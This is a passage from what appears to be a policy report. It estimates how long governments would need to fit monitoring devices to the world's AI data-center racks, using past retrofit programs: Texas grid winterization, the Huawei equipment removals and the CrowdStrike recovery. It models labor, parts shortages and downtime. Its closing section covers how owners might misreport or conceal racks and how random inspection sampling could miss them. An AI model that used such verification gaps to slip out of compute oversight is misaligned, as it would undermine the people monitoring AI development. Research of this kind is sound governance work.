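In February 2021 a winter storm froze equipment at Texas power plants and gas wells, and millions of people lost electricity. Federal investigators had recommended better winter protection after a similar storm ten years earlier, but Texas didn't require it until the governor signed a law on June 8, 2021. Regulators adopted detailed rules for power plants on October 21 and gave owners 41 days, until December 1, to comply.

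ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, then inspected 324 power plant units and transmission facilities, and reported in January 2022 that 321 had passed. The work was physical but mostly required ordinary products such as insulation, heaters and windbreaks. The rules also drew on recommendations that owners had known about for years, and many had presumably started work soon after the storm. Owners had more than nine months from the storm to finish the work.

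The 99 percent figure covers only the facilities that ERCOT inspected, and a plant that passed inspection could still have lost its gas supply. The state's gas regulator didn't adopt winter rules for gas facilities until August 2022, 18 months after the storm.

### What set the pace

| Program | Time allowed | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| German solar systems | 29 months | about 200,000 of 400,000 to 500,000 after 25 months |
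| German wind and other plants | about 16 months, longer with extensions | 98.5% of capacity after 45 months |
| British generators | 33 months from the first conversions | 27% of target capacity reported complete after 13 months |
| Oahu microinverters | none set | all 800,000 in one day, after preparation |
| Texas power plants | 41 days from the detailed rules | 99% of inspected facilities passed |

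Fitting a monitoring device to AI racks would resemble the German and British programs more than the Hawaiian one. If the device accepted remote updates, a mistake in its specification could be fixed without a second visit to every rack, although rival governments would want to control who could send the updates.

Large AI companies have an advantage over Germany's solar owners because a company that owns its chips and employs its own technicians can schedule work on thousands of racks without writing to thousands of people. The five largest owners alone could take an order past t50 with few appointments. At shared sites like Abilene, the order would have to specify which company must arrange the work. Germany gave this duty first to grid companies and then to owners, and both programs took years.

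Better hardware records could save time before the first visit. Germany's installers needed the exact model, serial number and software version of each inverter. A year into Britain's program, grid companies were still finding out which generators needed work. AI companies probably know their own hardware much better than a homeowner or farmer knows an inverter, and a government could ask them for that information before it settles on a device.

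## Telephone network retrofits: removing Huawei equipment and retuning radios

Most of the power grid retrofits only changed settings, but other government orders have required telephone companies to replace one manufacturer's equipment with another's while keeping service running. The United States and Britain both ordered the removal of equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, because they feared that China could use it to spy on their networks or disrupt them. Both removals have taken years, as did an older American program that moved police and fire radios to new frequencies to stop interference.

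### The American program to remove Huawei and ZTE

In March 2020 the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law. It required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, to pay small carriers to remove, replace and dispose of equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December, according to the Congressional Research Service. This was far too little to cover the more than 180 applications, which totaled nearly $5.6 billion according to a letter from members of Congress in Vote Smart's *Letter to Rosa DeLauro, Chair of the House Appropriations Committee*.

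On July 15, 2022, the FCC approved 126 applications from carriers with up to two million customers, but it could pay only 39.5 percent of their costs. In a letter to Congress, the FCC (2024) put the cost of all reasonable claims at $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than it had. Each carrier had a year to get its first payment and another year to finish, so the work should have ended by about July 2024, but the FCC repeatedly extended the deadlines.

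| As of | Deadline for finishing |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | about July 2024 at the latest |
| May 2024 | May 29, 2024 to February 4, 2025 |
| November 2024 | November 24, 2024 to June 21, 2025 |
| May 2025 | May 8, 2026 |
| May 2026 | August 6 to November 8, 2026, for 27 recipients |
| September 2026 | March 8, 2027, for the latest of them |

At first, the main reason for the delays was money. By November 20, 2024, the FCC had granted 139 extensions, 118 of them wholly or partly because of the funding gap (MeriTalk (2024)). Half of the recipients said they couldn't finish without more government money, and some feared having to shut down parts of their networks. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC made the first payments from that money on May 8, 2025, almost 34 months after approving the applications, and gave carriers one more year.

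On June 15, 2026, five weeks after the new deadline, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 applications (42 percent) as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Forty-seven months after the approvals, the program had therefore still not reached t50.

Earlier counts are hard to compare with this one. At the end of 2024, Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moving to Seek Rip and Replace Cash from U.S. Treasury* reported that 36 of the 126 participants had finished. A year later, the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) counted 13 certified applications. The number fell because carriers that had certified before the extra money arrived could use it for further work, and then had to certify again.

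The extra money was also slow to produce finished work. By the end of May 2026, a year after the FCC could pay in full, it had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had provided in 2020, and most of the money was unspent. Carriers can invoice after the work is done, and some of the original estimates may have been too high, so the low total doesn't mean that the later $3.08 billion was unnecessary.

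On September 4, 2026, the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the loan, which it said had supported the program's "completion". A day earlier, it had given four carriers more time.

### What delayed carriers that had the money

By December 2025 no carrier was citing a lack of funding, so the 27 extensions that the FCC granted on May 1, 2026, show what else can delay a retrofit. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) gives the strongest reason for each extension.

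| Main reason | Recipients | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Late or faulty parts, software or disposal services | 13 | 36 |
| Permits and leases | 7 | 16 |
| Weather and remote sites | 3 | 3 |
| Access to customers' premises | 2 | 8 |
| Payments that the FCC had suspended | 2 | 2 |

One company, Viaero, accounts for 22 of the applications in the first row. Its delay alone kept 17 percent of all applications in the program open.

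A few missing parts could stop a project. Advantage Cellular could install its three missing pieces of equipment in a few days, but its supplier delayed delivery from February to May. Viaero couldn't send a crew to a tower until every part was there. Pine Telephone started installing a router in January 2026 but found that its supplier had chosen a model that didn't work with the network. The right one wasn't due until the end of May, and adjusting the network would then take ten weeks.

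Some carriers were competing with AI companies for parts. Viaero blamed data center construction for a shortage of power distribution units. NfinityLink, which had to find a new supplier for its core network equipment, faced a wait of up to 12 months for the same reason, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026). If a government halted new AI data centers in a crisis, that might free some of these parts for a retrofit.

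Viaero called the lack of qualified workers "a primary source of delay", but labor isn't in the table because the FCC listed only one reason per recipient. Few people are trained to work on towers, and large carriers and federal broadband programs needed the same crews. The owner of Country Wireless's last five tower sites admits only crews it has certified. When the scheduled crew withdrew in 2026, the replacement couldn't start until September.

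Permits could take longer than the work itself. Union Telephone had 115 sites on government or tribal land, where approval typically took 15 months and in one case took 51 months. Pine Belt Cellular had to wait until the fall to work on one tower because of a migratory bird's nest. In Alaska, TelAlaska depended on barges that run only from about May to September.

In the June 2026 report, 35 percent of recipients mentioned supply problems, up from 17 percent six months earlier. The shares citing labor and weather also rose, to 15 percent each. Conditions may have worsened, but carriers stop filing once they finish, so those still filing are increasingly the ones with the hardest problems. In the last reports from an AI retrofit, planners could mistake the same effect for worsening conditions.

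### Removing equipment was faster than replacing it

The 42 percent figure understates how much Huawei and ZTE equipment had been removed. The FCC counts an application as complete only when the carrier has removed all the old equipment, disposed of it and installed a replacement. At least five of the 27 recipients with extensions had already removed all their old equipment. A sixth, Pine Belt, had switched it all off but still had to remove some of it from a tower. Copper Valley Wireless had finished removal at 41 of its 42 sites. The security risk was largely over for these carriers.

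Most carriers couldn't remove their old equipment before installing replacements, because customers would have lost service. Point Broadband had to replace the Huawei devices at 1,500 customers' premises before it could change the routers those devices connected to. Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, can't run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to switch over the whole country at once. It can do that only after flight tests and safety certification, and its supplier was many months late with the software.

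An order to replace AI chips while keeping services running would face this problem, but an order to unplug the cables between AI racks would avoid it if the government accepted the loss of computing power.

### Britain's deadlines for Huawei

In January 2020 the British government gave operators three years to remove Huawei from the core of their networks, the central systems that route traffic and manage accounts, and to limit it to 35 percent of the equipment elsewhere in their newest networks. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks altogether by the end of 2027. The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027* gives an expected cost of £2 billion.

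Twenty-seven months after that announcement, on October 13, 2022, the government sent binding directions with 12 requirements to 35 operators (UK government, *Monitoring direction under s105Z12*). It confirmed the 2027 date but gave operators until December 2023, instead of January 2023, to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). BT, the largest operator, had blamed Covid-19 lockdowns for delays and warned that moving too quickly could cause outages (Fierce Network, *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*).

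BT missed the later date too, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024), though its mobile network EE had met the 35 percent limit due in July 2023. BT had removed 99 percent of the core equipment on time. The rest managed customers' data bundles and didn't carry traffic, and BT was still building a replacement, according to Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network*.

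BT appears to be the only large mobile operator that missed the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the network core. Virgin Media O2 told the Financial Times that it had removed everything required, while Vodafone said it had never had Huawei equipment in its core. BT put the cost of its whole removal at £500 million.

BT removed 99 percent of the core equipment less than 15 months after the binding order, but 47 months after the January 2020 decision. It had chosen Ericsson as its new supplier in 2020, so much of the preparation was done before the order was issued.

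Operators' progress in removing Huawei equipment from masts is not public. BT said after missing the core deadline that it was on target for 2027 (TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*). Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, collects progress figures but keeps them confidential. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2024) confirms only that its report on the core reached the minister on March 27, 2024. In 2026, Ofcom said that it had no list of operators that had broken the rules, and that the responsible government department would have one (Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026)). About a year before the 2027 deadline, outsiders can't calculate a t50 for the masts.

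### Retuning police and fire radios

The American reorganization of the 800 MHz band took about five times as long as planned, even though it needed little new technology and a company had agreed to pay for it.

Police, fire and ambulance services shared this band with Nextel, a mobile phone company. Their channels were mixed together, and an officer's radio could stop working near a Nextel tower. In July 2004 the FCC ordered the two groups to move to separate parts of the band. Nextel, which soon merged with Sprint, would pay everyone's moving costs and receive other frequencies in return.

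The moves had to happen in a fixed order, because two groups couldn't use the same channels at once:

1. Businesses, other users and Nextel itself left the lowest channels.
2. Public-safety agencies moved from the top of the band into the space this created.
3. Nextel took over channels that the agencies had left.

In the second step, each agency listed its radios and agreed on a budget with Sprint. Technicians then programmed the radios with both the old and new channels, replacing any that were too old to reprogram. The agency could switch over its base stations only after this was done. Technicians often had to handle every radio again afterward to delete the old channels. Neighboring police and fire departments also needed each other's channels for joint emergencies, so an agency couldn't choose its switchover date alone.

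The FCC allowed 36 months for the retuning, starting on June 27, 2005. At the deadline in June 2008, many public-safety agencies were far from finished, and the FCC granted extensions. Agencies near the Mexican border couldn't move to their final channels until the United States and Mexico agreed on how to share the band. The two countries signed that agreement in June 2012, four years after the original deadline. The FCC formally closed the program in April 2021, almost 16 years after it started. Some of the last years went to paperwork and settling accounts, so the last radio was ready before then.

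More than 2,000 license holders moved, and Sprint spent roughly $3.6 billion. There was enough money, but Sprint had to pay only reasonable costs, so the work was delayed while agencies spent months negotiating their budgets, sometimes with a mediator. A government in a hurry could have paid first and checked the bills later, but it would still have had to clear the channels in order and keep every emergency service on the air.

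Technicians could also have to visit each rack in an AI data center twice. If racks with and without a new network device have to work together during the changeover, technicians may need to return to each rack to turn off the temporary settings that allowed this.

### Did the emergency speed up the work?

| Program | Participants | Cost | Planned time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Huawei and ZTE removal | 126 applications from smaller carriers | $4.98 billion in approved estimates, including larger carriers | up to 24 months from approval | 42% of applications complete after 47 months |
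| British network cores | BT was the late operator | part of the £2 billion below | 36 months from January 2020 | 99% removed at BT after 47 months |
| British 5G networks | 35 operators | about £2 billion | about 90 months from July 2020 | due at the end of 2027 |
| US 800 MHz band | over 2,000 license holders | about $3.6 billion | 36 months | about 190 months |

The security threat did stop new purchases quickly. From January 2021, less than six months after the announcement, British operators could no longer buy Huawei 5G equipment. The threat also made carriers remove equipment they would otherwise have kept.

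There is little sign that the UK's ban made operators remove Huawei equipment faster than they would have in an ordinary upgrade. In July 2020 BT's chief executive, Philip Jansen, said that operators would ideally have seven years to take Huawei out of 5G but could probably manage in five. The government gave them seven, which is close to the normal working life of mobile network equipment, so operators could replace much of it at about the time they would have anyway. BT had also announced in December 2018, before any ban, that it would remove Huawei from EE's core within two years. It was still working on its core five years later, even with a legal deadline.

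Neither government treated the threat as an emergency that justified cutting off customers. Congress left the American funding gap open for more than two years after the FCC measured it. These programs therefore show how fast democracies acted on a serious but distant danger. A government that believed it had only months could accept outages and act faster.

### Delays that money could and could not remove

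Waiting for funding accounts for roughly two-thirds of the extra time that smaller American carriers have been given to remove Huawei equipment. The original plan ended in July 2024, and the latest extension for these carriers ends in March 2027, 32 months later. The wait for full funding pushed the common deadline to May 2026, which accounts for 22 of those months, and the other ten were added after the money had arrived.

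This split probably overstates the effect of the funding shortfall. Of the 139 extensions granted by November 2024, 21 had nothing to do with the shortfall, and waits for parts and crews would have delayed some of the other carriers even with full funding. But a carrier short of money could also lose its crew, because suppliers might move to carriers outside the program, as the FCC warned in 2024.

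A government in crisis could provide the money on the first day and waive many of its own permits. But of the 65 applications extended in May 2026, only 18 (28 percent) were delayed mainly by permits or suspended payments. The other 47 were waiting mainly for parts, software, disposal, better weather or access to customers' premises.

Checking invoices was a fairly small obstacle. In early 2026 the FCC took about two weeks on average to review a claim, and it judged less than 0.1 percent of payments improper. By then, paying carriers in advance would have saved most of them little time, though it would have helped the two whose payments the FCC had suspended.

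The slowest carriers have 22 months between full funding and the latest extended deadline, but they had already been working with partial funding for years. A fully funded program starting from nothing could take longer. The largest AI companies can pay for a retrofit themselves, and their racks are easier to reach than telecom equipment on mountaintops or in customers' homes. They would still depend on suppliers and skilled technicians, and a government would have to decide which AI services could stop during the work.

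## Labor, parts and downtime: how long installation would take

Parts, crews and the need to keep services running delayed the Huawei replacements and would also limit how fast technicians could modify the world's AI racks. A planner can roughly quantify each constraint.

### The installation formula

The labor needed gives a first estimate of the time:

days = (racks × hours per rack × rework factor) ÷ (workers × productive hours per day)

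The rework factor is one plus the share of the work that technicians have to repeat. Productive hours leave out travel, security checks and waiting for access.

Suppose the order covers 300,000 racks, a round number below the middle estimate of 375,000. If each rack takes 20 hours and a quarter of the work needs repeating, the job takes 300,000 × 20 × 1.25 = 7.5 million hours. Ten thousand trained workers, each with 6 productive hours a day, supply 60,000 hours a day, so they would finish in 125 days.

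The 20 hours are an assumption that would suit a device installed in each of a rack's 18 compute trays, at about an hour per tray plus two hours to shut down and restart the rack. A device that attaches to a cable between racks might take only two hours.

The 125-day estimate also depends on 10,000 people working every day of the week. With a five-day week, the job takes 175 calendar days. If the workforce grows steadily from zero to 10,000 over the first 60 days, the job takes another 30 working days.

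By the same formula, the Abilene campus, with about 5,600 racks, would need 140,000 hours of work, which about 190 technicians could finish in 125 days.

### The downtime limit

Technicians would have to switch off most racks to open them, and owners or governments may not accept many racks being off at once. This sets a minimum duration, however many workers there are:

minimum days = days off per rack ÷ share of racks that may be off at once

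If 5 percent of racks may be off at once and each is off for three days, installation takes at least 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 days. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of racks, so it is the same for Abilene as for the whole world. A room with two racks can't keep to a 5 percent limit, because switching off one rack halves its computing power. Its owner would need an exemption or borrowed capacity elsewhere.

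The slower of the two limits determines how long installation takes. In the example, labor is the slower limit, and the work takes 125 days, with an average of 7,200 racks (2.4 percent) off at any time. Doubling the workforce to 20,000 would cut the time to about 63 days. Adding workers beyond roughly 20,800 would not shorten it further unless more racks could be off at once.

### Which numbers matter most

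The next table changes one number at a time and gives the slower of the two limits. The range for racks comes from the earlier count, and the other ranges are guesses.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 300,000 | 190,000 to 735,000 | 79 to 306 |
| Hours per rack | 20 | 2 to 40 | 60 to 250 |
| Work repeated | 25% | 5% to 100% | 105 to 200 |
| Workers | 10,000 | 30,000 to 3,000 | 60 to 417 |
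| Productive hours per day | 6 | 8 to 4 | 94 to 188 |
| Share of racks off at once | 5% | 10% to 1% | 125 to 300 |
| Days off per rack | 3 | 1 to 7 | 125 to 140 |

Doubling the hours per rack has the same effect on the labor limit as doubling the racks or halving the workers, but some of these numbers are more uncertain than others. The number of workers has the widest range of results in the table, followed by the number of racks and the hours per rack.

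Hours per rack are the easiest of these to change, because engineers largely determine them when they design the device. Below 9.6 hours per rack, the downtime limit determines how long the job takes, so saving more labor doesn't shorten it. A designer who has reached that point should work on reducing the time each rack is off.

### Finding, training and vetting workers

Ten thousand people is a small share of the trades they would come from. The United States alone had 818,700 electricians in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, and 10,000 would be 1.2 percent of them. But most already have work, and data center builders are competing for them. Data center projects often pay electricians much more than other construction projects do, and contractors in Virginia, Georgia and the Carolinas report persistent shortages, according to EnergyNow (2026). Northern Virginia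 is also one of the places where a retrofit would need the most people.

Operators are short of staff for the buildings they already run. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 percent had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier, and that 28 percent had lost staff to competitors. The share reporting a gap in electrical skills rose from 25 percent in 2023 to 38 percent. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported that US employers had been advertising half of their technician vacancies for over a month.

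Few existing technicians have worked on AI racks. Nvidia's recent AI racks draw over 100 kilowatts, but in the Uptime survey, 76 percent of respondents had no rack at their data center drawing 30 kilowatts or more, and only 13 percent had any drawing 50 or more. A technician from an ordinary data center would probably need to learn how to handle liquid cooling before opening an AI rack.

Training new electricians takes too long to help in a crisis. The main American union program takes five years and 10,000 hours of work, and non-union programs are only about a year shorter, according to Quartz (2026). But a retrofit would need qualified electricians mainly where the device requires a new power circuit. Fitting one device to a few models of rack is a narrow task, and people who already work with cables or servers might learn it in a few weeks on practice racks.

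Network installers are an obvious group to recruit from. The staffing company Kelly Services recommends hiring from telecommunications and grid operations (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). But the projects to replace Huawei equipment were also short of trained crews, so some of these workers would be leaving another urgent job.

Security vetting could take longer than training. Full government clearances often take months, and waiting for them could use up most of the 125 days. The owners' technicians already have access to the buildings, so they could escort newcomers. If one vetted technician supervised four others, a workforce of 10,000 would need only 2,000 vetted people. This might satisfy a government dealing with its own companies, but a rival state would also want to know who had touched its monitoring devices.

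### Waiting for parts

Installation can't end before the last parts arrive. A factory that makes 2,000 devices a day needs 150 days to supply 300,000 racks, and it first has to get the components.

The scarcest component in a network tap may be the FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after buying it. Sourceability's *AI chip demand is contributing to ongoing FPGA shortage* (2026) gives lead times of 52 weeks or more and attributes them to demand from data centers. Fusion Worldwide (2026) gives 40 to more than 52 weeks for two of AMD's main product families. Both companies distribute parts and benefit when worried buyers order early, but Zhitongcaijing (2026) reports a similar wait in China, about 52 weeks for imported chips compared with the usual 8 to 12.

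Changing suppliers may not help, because a new chip requires a new design and new tests, which Fusion Worldwide calls "a two year answer to a two month problem". This complicates the recommendation in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* to build each tap from several separate devices with different supply chains, so that they can check each other. Using separate devices makes sabotage harder, but it multiplies the number of chips needed and requires several suppliers to deliver on time.

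Optical parts are also scarce, mainly the lasers inside transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back for fast links between racks. According to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* (2026), suppliers are doubling capacity for two important types of laser to about 50.7 million a month in 2026, but Nvidia, Google and Meta are reserving capacity in advance. DRAMeXchange reports that lead times for one of these types extend beyond 2027.

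A retrofit would need few transceivers compared with the number being made. Yole Group expects manufacturers to ship about 150 million of the fastest kinds in 2026 and 2027 combined. If each of 300,000 racks needed eight, the retrofit would need 2.4 million, or about 12 days of that output. A tap at the edge of a data center could also use slower transceivers, and the splitter that copies the light contains no laser.

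Part of a long lead time is therefore time spent waiting behind other orders. Governments with powers such as the US Defense Production Act could move their orders to the front of the queue. If the wait for programmable chips then fell to the usual 8 to 12 weeks, it would be at least 40 weeks shorter. Priority can't help with a part whose design is unfinished, and it works only where governments have such powers over the factories.

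Electrical equipment has the longest waits. The average wait for a large power transformer in the United States is about 128 weeks, and the biggest take three to five years, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. Giga Energy, which sells transformers, gives a wait of at least 40 weeks for the smaller kind that many data center projects need. These waits would mainly delay an order to move chips into fewer buildings.

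### Would stopping new construction help?

A government could free crews and parts by halting construction of new data centers. The industry is large enough for this to help, with spending on AI chips and data centers approaching $1 trillion in 2026. If each of the 10,000 workers cost $1,000 a day, 125 days of work would cost $1.25 billion, a little over 0.1% of that spending.

Much of the construction workforce has the right skills. Electrical work accounts for 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data center, according to a union estimate in Fortune (2026). Data centers need far more workers during construction than afterward, according to Quartz. Press reports in 2025 said about 6,000 people were building the Abilene campus. Two sites of that size would have more workers than the example needs, though many of them pour concrete or put up steel. The crews that install racks and cables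 would be the most useful, and at a partly finished campus they would already be working near running machines.

A halt would free fewer workers than one might expect from the number of announced projects, because stopping a project that hasn't broken ground frees hardly anyone. Giga Energy cites a Bloomberg report that only about a third of the 12 gigawatts of American capacity due in 2026 was under active construction.

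The workers might also leave for other jobs before the devices were ready. The risk seems moderate in the United States, because other construction is weaker. Classet (2026) reports that contractors working on data centers had 11.4 months of work booked in July, compared with 7.5 months for other contractors. A government could pay crews to stay and train while factories made the devices. This would cost little compared with the delay of hiring them again.

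Parts would also become easier to get. Demand for fast optical parts exceeds supply by roughly 30 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained*, and AI data centers are a major cause. A halt would reduce that demand and leave some finished parts without a buyer. The device could use these parts only if its designers had chosen types that data centers already use.

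### CrowdStrike: millions of urgent repairs

The best recent measure of how fast people can do urgent work on computers is the recovery from the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't restart normally to receive the correction, so someone had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file.

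The table combines CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) with a notice from the American Hospital Association, AHA (2024).

| Date | Event | Windows sensors online |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | Machines crash and manual repairs begin | no figure |
| July 21 | AHA sends hospitals a Microsoft recovery tool | no figure |
| July 22 | CrowdStrike introduces automated repairs | no figure |
| July 24 | | over 97% |
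| July 29 | | about 99% |

A "sensor" is CrowdStrike's software on one machine. The percentages compare the number of sensors online with the number before the update, so they include machines that never crashed. If a third of the machines had crashed, 97 percent online would mean that owners had restored only 91 percent of the crashed ones. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so we can't tell from the July 29 figure whether the last 1 percent of machines were broken or just switched off. Owners probably restored 90 percent of the crashed machines within six days (t90), but the time they took to restore 99 percent (t99) is unknown.

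Several things slowed the last repairs. Many machines had encrypted disks, and technicians needed a separate recovery key for each one. Some machines were laptops in people's homes or screens high on airport walls. CrowdStrike blamed differences in how complex its customers' systems were. Delta Air Lines' chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and the airline didn't return to normal until July 25, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. After repairing its computers, an airline still had to get its planes and crews back into position.

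If every machine had needed 15 minutes of work, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, more than a quarter of the labor in the rack example. Finishing that in six days would have taken 35,000 people working ten hours a day. The real total is unknown because owners restored some machines remotely or by restarting them repeatedly.

An AI retrofit would almost certainly be slower than the CrowdStrike repair, which needed no new parts and had instructions available within hours. The owners of the affected machines already employed people who knew where the machines were, and every owner wanted them working again. Under a monitoring order, the machines would already be working when the technicians arrived, and some owners would not want the work done. The CrowdStrike recovery is therefore better evidence of how fast the hands-on stage could go under ideal conditions than of how long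 a whole program would take.

### Hospitals, banks and other services

The July 2024 failure also showed the harm that too much downtime can do. Many American hospitals canceled elective surgery and outpatient appointments, and some emergency call centers went down, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, had 45,000 computers crash and switched to paper records (Healthcare Brew). The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion (CBS News, *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*).

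A planned shutdown of AI racks would be less dangerous, because hospitals and banks would have notice and keep most of their essential records on ordinary servers. But they increasingly use AI services for work such as writing medical notes and detecting fraud, and they may not know which racks those services run on. The racks' owners would have to find out before switching any off.

The financial cost looks bearable. Classet cites an estimate that a month's delay to a 60-megawatt data center costs $14.2 million. At that rate, switching off every AI rack in the world once for three days would cost about $800 million. The actual cost would probably be several times higher, because AI chips are worth much more than the building around them.

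Accidents could be worse than the planned downtime. Of the operators in the Uptime survey who had suffered a damaging outage, 89 percent said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Power problems caused 56 percent of the most recent damaging outages. Tired crews working quickly around live electrical equipment would make outages more likely, and one mistake in a shared power room could also cut power to ordinary servers.

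A complete duplicate of the power equipment lets technicians work on one power supply while the other keeps the racks running, but opening a rack still stops the chips inside it. In the same survey, 44 percent of operators said they mostly had such a duplicate.

A government could set a different downtime limit for each kind of work. Training runs can pause and resume from a saved copy, so owners could switch off many of the racks used for training at once. Suppose a tenth of all racks support critical services, such as hospitals and banks, and only 2 percent of that group may be off at a time. If each rack takes three days, this group would need at least 150 days, longer than the 125 days that labor requires for all racks, so its racks would be the last to be monitored. The government would also have to check owners' claims about which racks are critical.

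In a severe enough crisis, a government could drop the downtime limit and order every rack to stay off until technicians had fitted its device. This would end the danger from unmonitored racks much sooner, but it would cause a far greater loss of service, which could last until the final installation.

### What AI could and could not speed up

AI could help most with the stages before installation. It can write and check the device's software, search a design for weaknesses and compare thousands of purchase records with a list of racks. It could also write separate instructions for each model of rack.

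Using AI to speed up individual stages would bring the end date forward by less than the total time saved. If AI halved the time for specification, development and testing in the invented 17-month timetable, the monitoring device would be ready in month 4 instead of month 8. But manufacturing would also have to wait for the binding order, which would still take four months after the specification, until the middle of month 6. Manufacturing would start two and a half months earlier instead of four. Some tests would also be hard to halve, because engineers have to run a device hot for weeks to find out whether it survives.

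AI could help technicians find mistakes during installation. Reducing repeated work from 25 to 10 percent would shorten the 125 days to 110. Donnellan and colleagues found that 55 percent of operators would let a properly trained AI write operating procedures and 71 percent would let it analyze sensor data, but only 16 percent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. Operators could change their minds quickly in a crisis, and few had much experience with such tools. For now, most would want a person to approve each change to a running data center. The AI helping technicians could also become unavailable if an order switched off too many racks.

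Robots are much further from replacing the technicians. They already work in some data centers, mostly on jobs that engineers designed for them. Robotic arms have fetched tape cartridges for decades from storage libraries where every cartridge has the same shape and a known place. Microsoft researchers have built prototypes that handle optical connectors. Opening an older AI server means moving cables and coolant hoses that may be in a slightly different position in every rack. Nvidia's newest trays have no cables or hoses inside and should be easier for a robot, but most racks in service are older.

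A robot would also have to be very reliable. One that fitted the device correctly in 99 percent of trays would get through all 18 trays in a rack without a mistake only 83 percent of the time, leaving about 50,000 of the 300,000 racks for people to repair. Robots could still save labor by carrying parts or doing the simplest steps, but someone would have to build and test enough of them first. A government that needed to start within months would have to plan on people doing the work.

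## Checking compliance and estimating what was missed

When installation ends, owners will report how many racks they have changed. These reports will understate how many racks remain unchanged, because an owner who hid some racks won't report them. The government has to estimate the number of hidden racks itself.

### Four kinds of unchanged equipment

| Why equipment is unchanged | Past example | What reduces it |
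|---|---|---|
| Late | BT's last 1 percent of Huawei core equipment | money and crews |
| Exempt | halon systems on European military ships, allowed until 2040 | narrow exemptions with end dates |
| Misreported | 54 Medicare systems that the US health department wrongly reported as compliant | independent checks |
| Concealed | secret CFC-11 production in China after the ban | intelligence and penalties |

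Late and exempt racks appear in honest reports, but misreported and concealed ones don't. If nobody has changed the undeclared racks, the true share changed is:

share of declared racks reported as changed × share of those reports that are true × share of all racks that owners declared

Suppose owners report that 97 percent of their declared racks have been changed, as in month 24 of the invented curve. If 1 percent of those reports are false and owners never declared 3 percent of the world's racks, the true share is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.97, or 93.1 percent. That leaves 6.9 percent of racks unchanged, more than twice the 3 percent shown in the reports.

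### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can test the reports without opening every rack. If a share f of the declared racks is unchanged and inspectors check n racks at random, their chance of finding at least one unchanged rack is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1 percent and n is 300, the chance is about 95 percent. The total number of racks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The next table shows how many checks are needed for a 95 percent chance at each value of f, and how much computing power that share represents if the world has 36 million H100-equivalents.

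| Share unchanged | Checks needed | H100-equivalents unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.8 million |
| 1% | 299 | 360,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 36,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 3,600 |

Even if 300 checks find nothing wrong, almost 1 percent of the racks could still be unchanged, and together those racks would have 11 times the computing power of CoreWeave's site in Dalton.

A worldwide sample could also easily miss a single noncompliant site. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about 550 Blackwell racks, or 0.15 percent of the middle estimate of 375,000 racks worldwide. If all 550 were unchanged and every other rack complied, a sample of 300 racks would have only a 36 percent chance of including at least one of the unchanged racks. Inspectors therefore need a sample from every site.

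The formula assumes that inspectors choose the racks themselves and always recognize an unchanged one. If they recognize only half of the unchanged racks they check, the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks at f = 1 percent falls from 95 to 78 percent.

The sample also can't reveal racks altered after the visit. Seals and cameras help with those, though Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave the building. Without such equipment, inspectors have to keep coming back. If they return at random times, twice a year on average, an altered rack would go unnoticed for at least six months on average. Racks at undeclared sites can't be in the sample.

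### How many inspectors it would take

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, is the obvious comparison. In recent years its roughly 300 inspectors have carried out about 3,000 inspections and other checks a year at some 1,300 places. They spend around 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 47 days each.

The earlier count suggested 470 to 1,020 AI sites, excluding small rooms. If there are 750 and four inspectors spend five days at each, the inspections would take 15,000 inspector-days, slightly more than the IAEA's entire fieldwork for a year. Working in pairs for six productive hours a day, at an hour per rack, the four could check 60 racks per site. They would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unchanged rack if 5 percent of the site's racks are unchanged, but only a 45 percent chance if 1 percent are.

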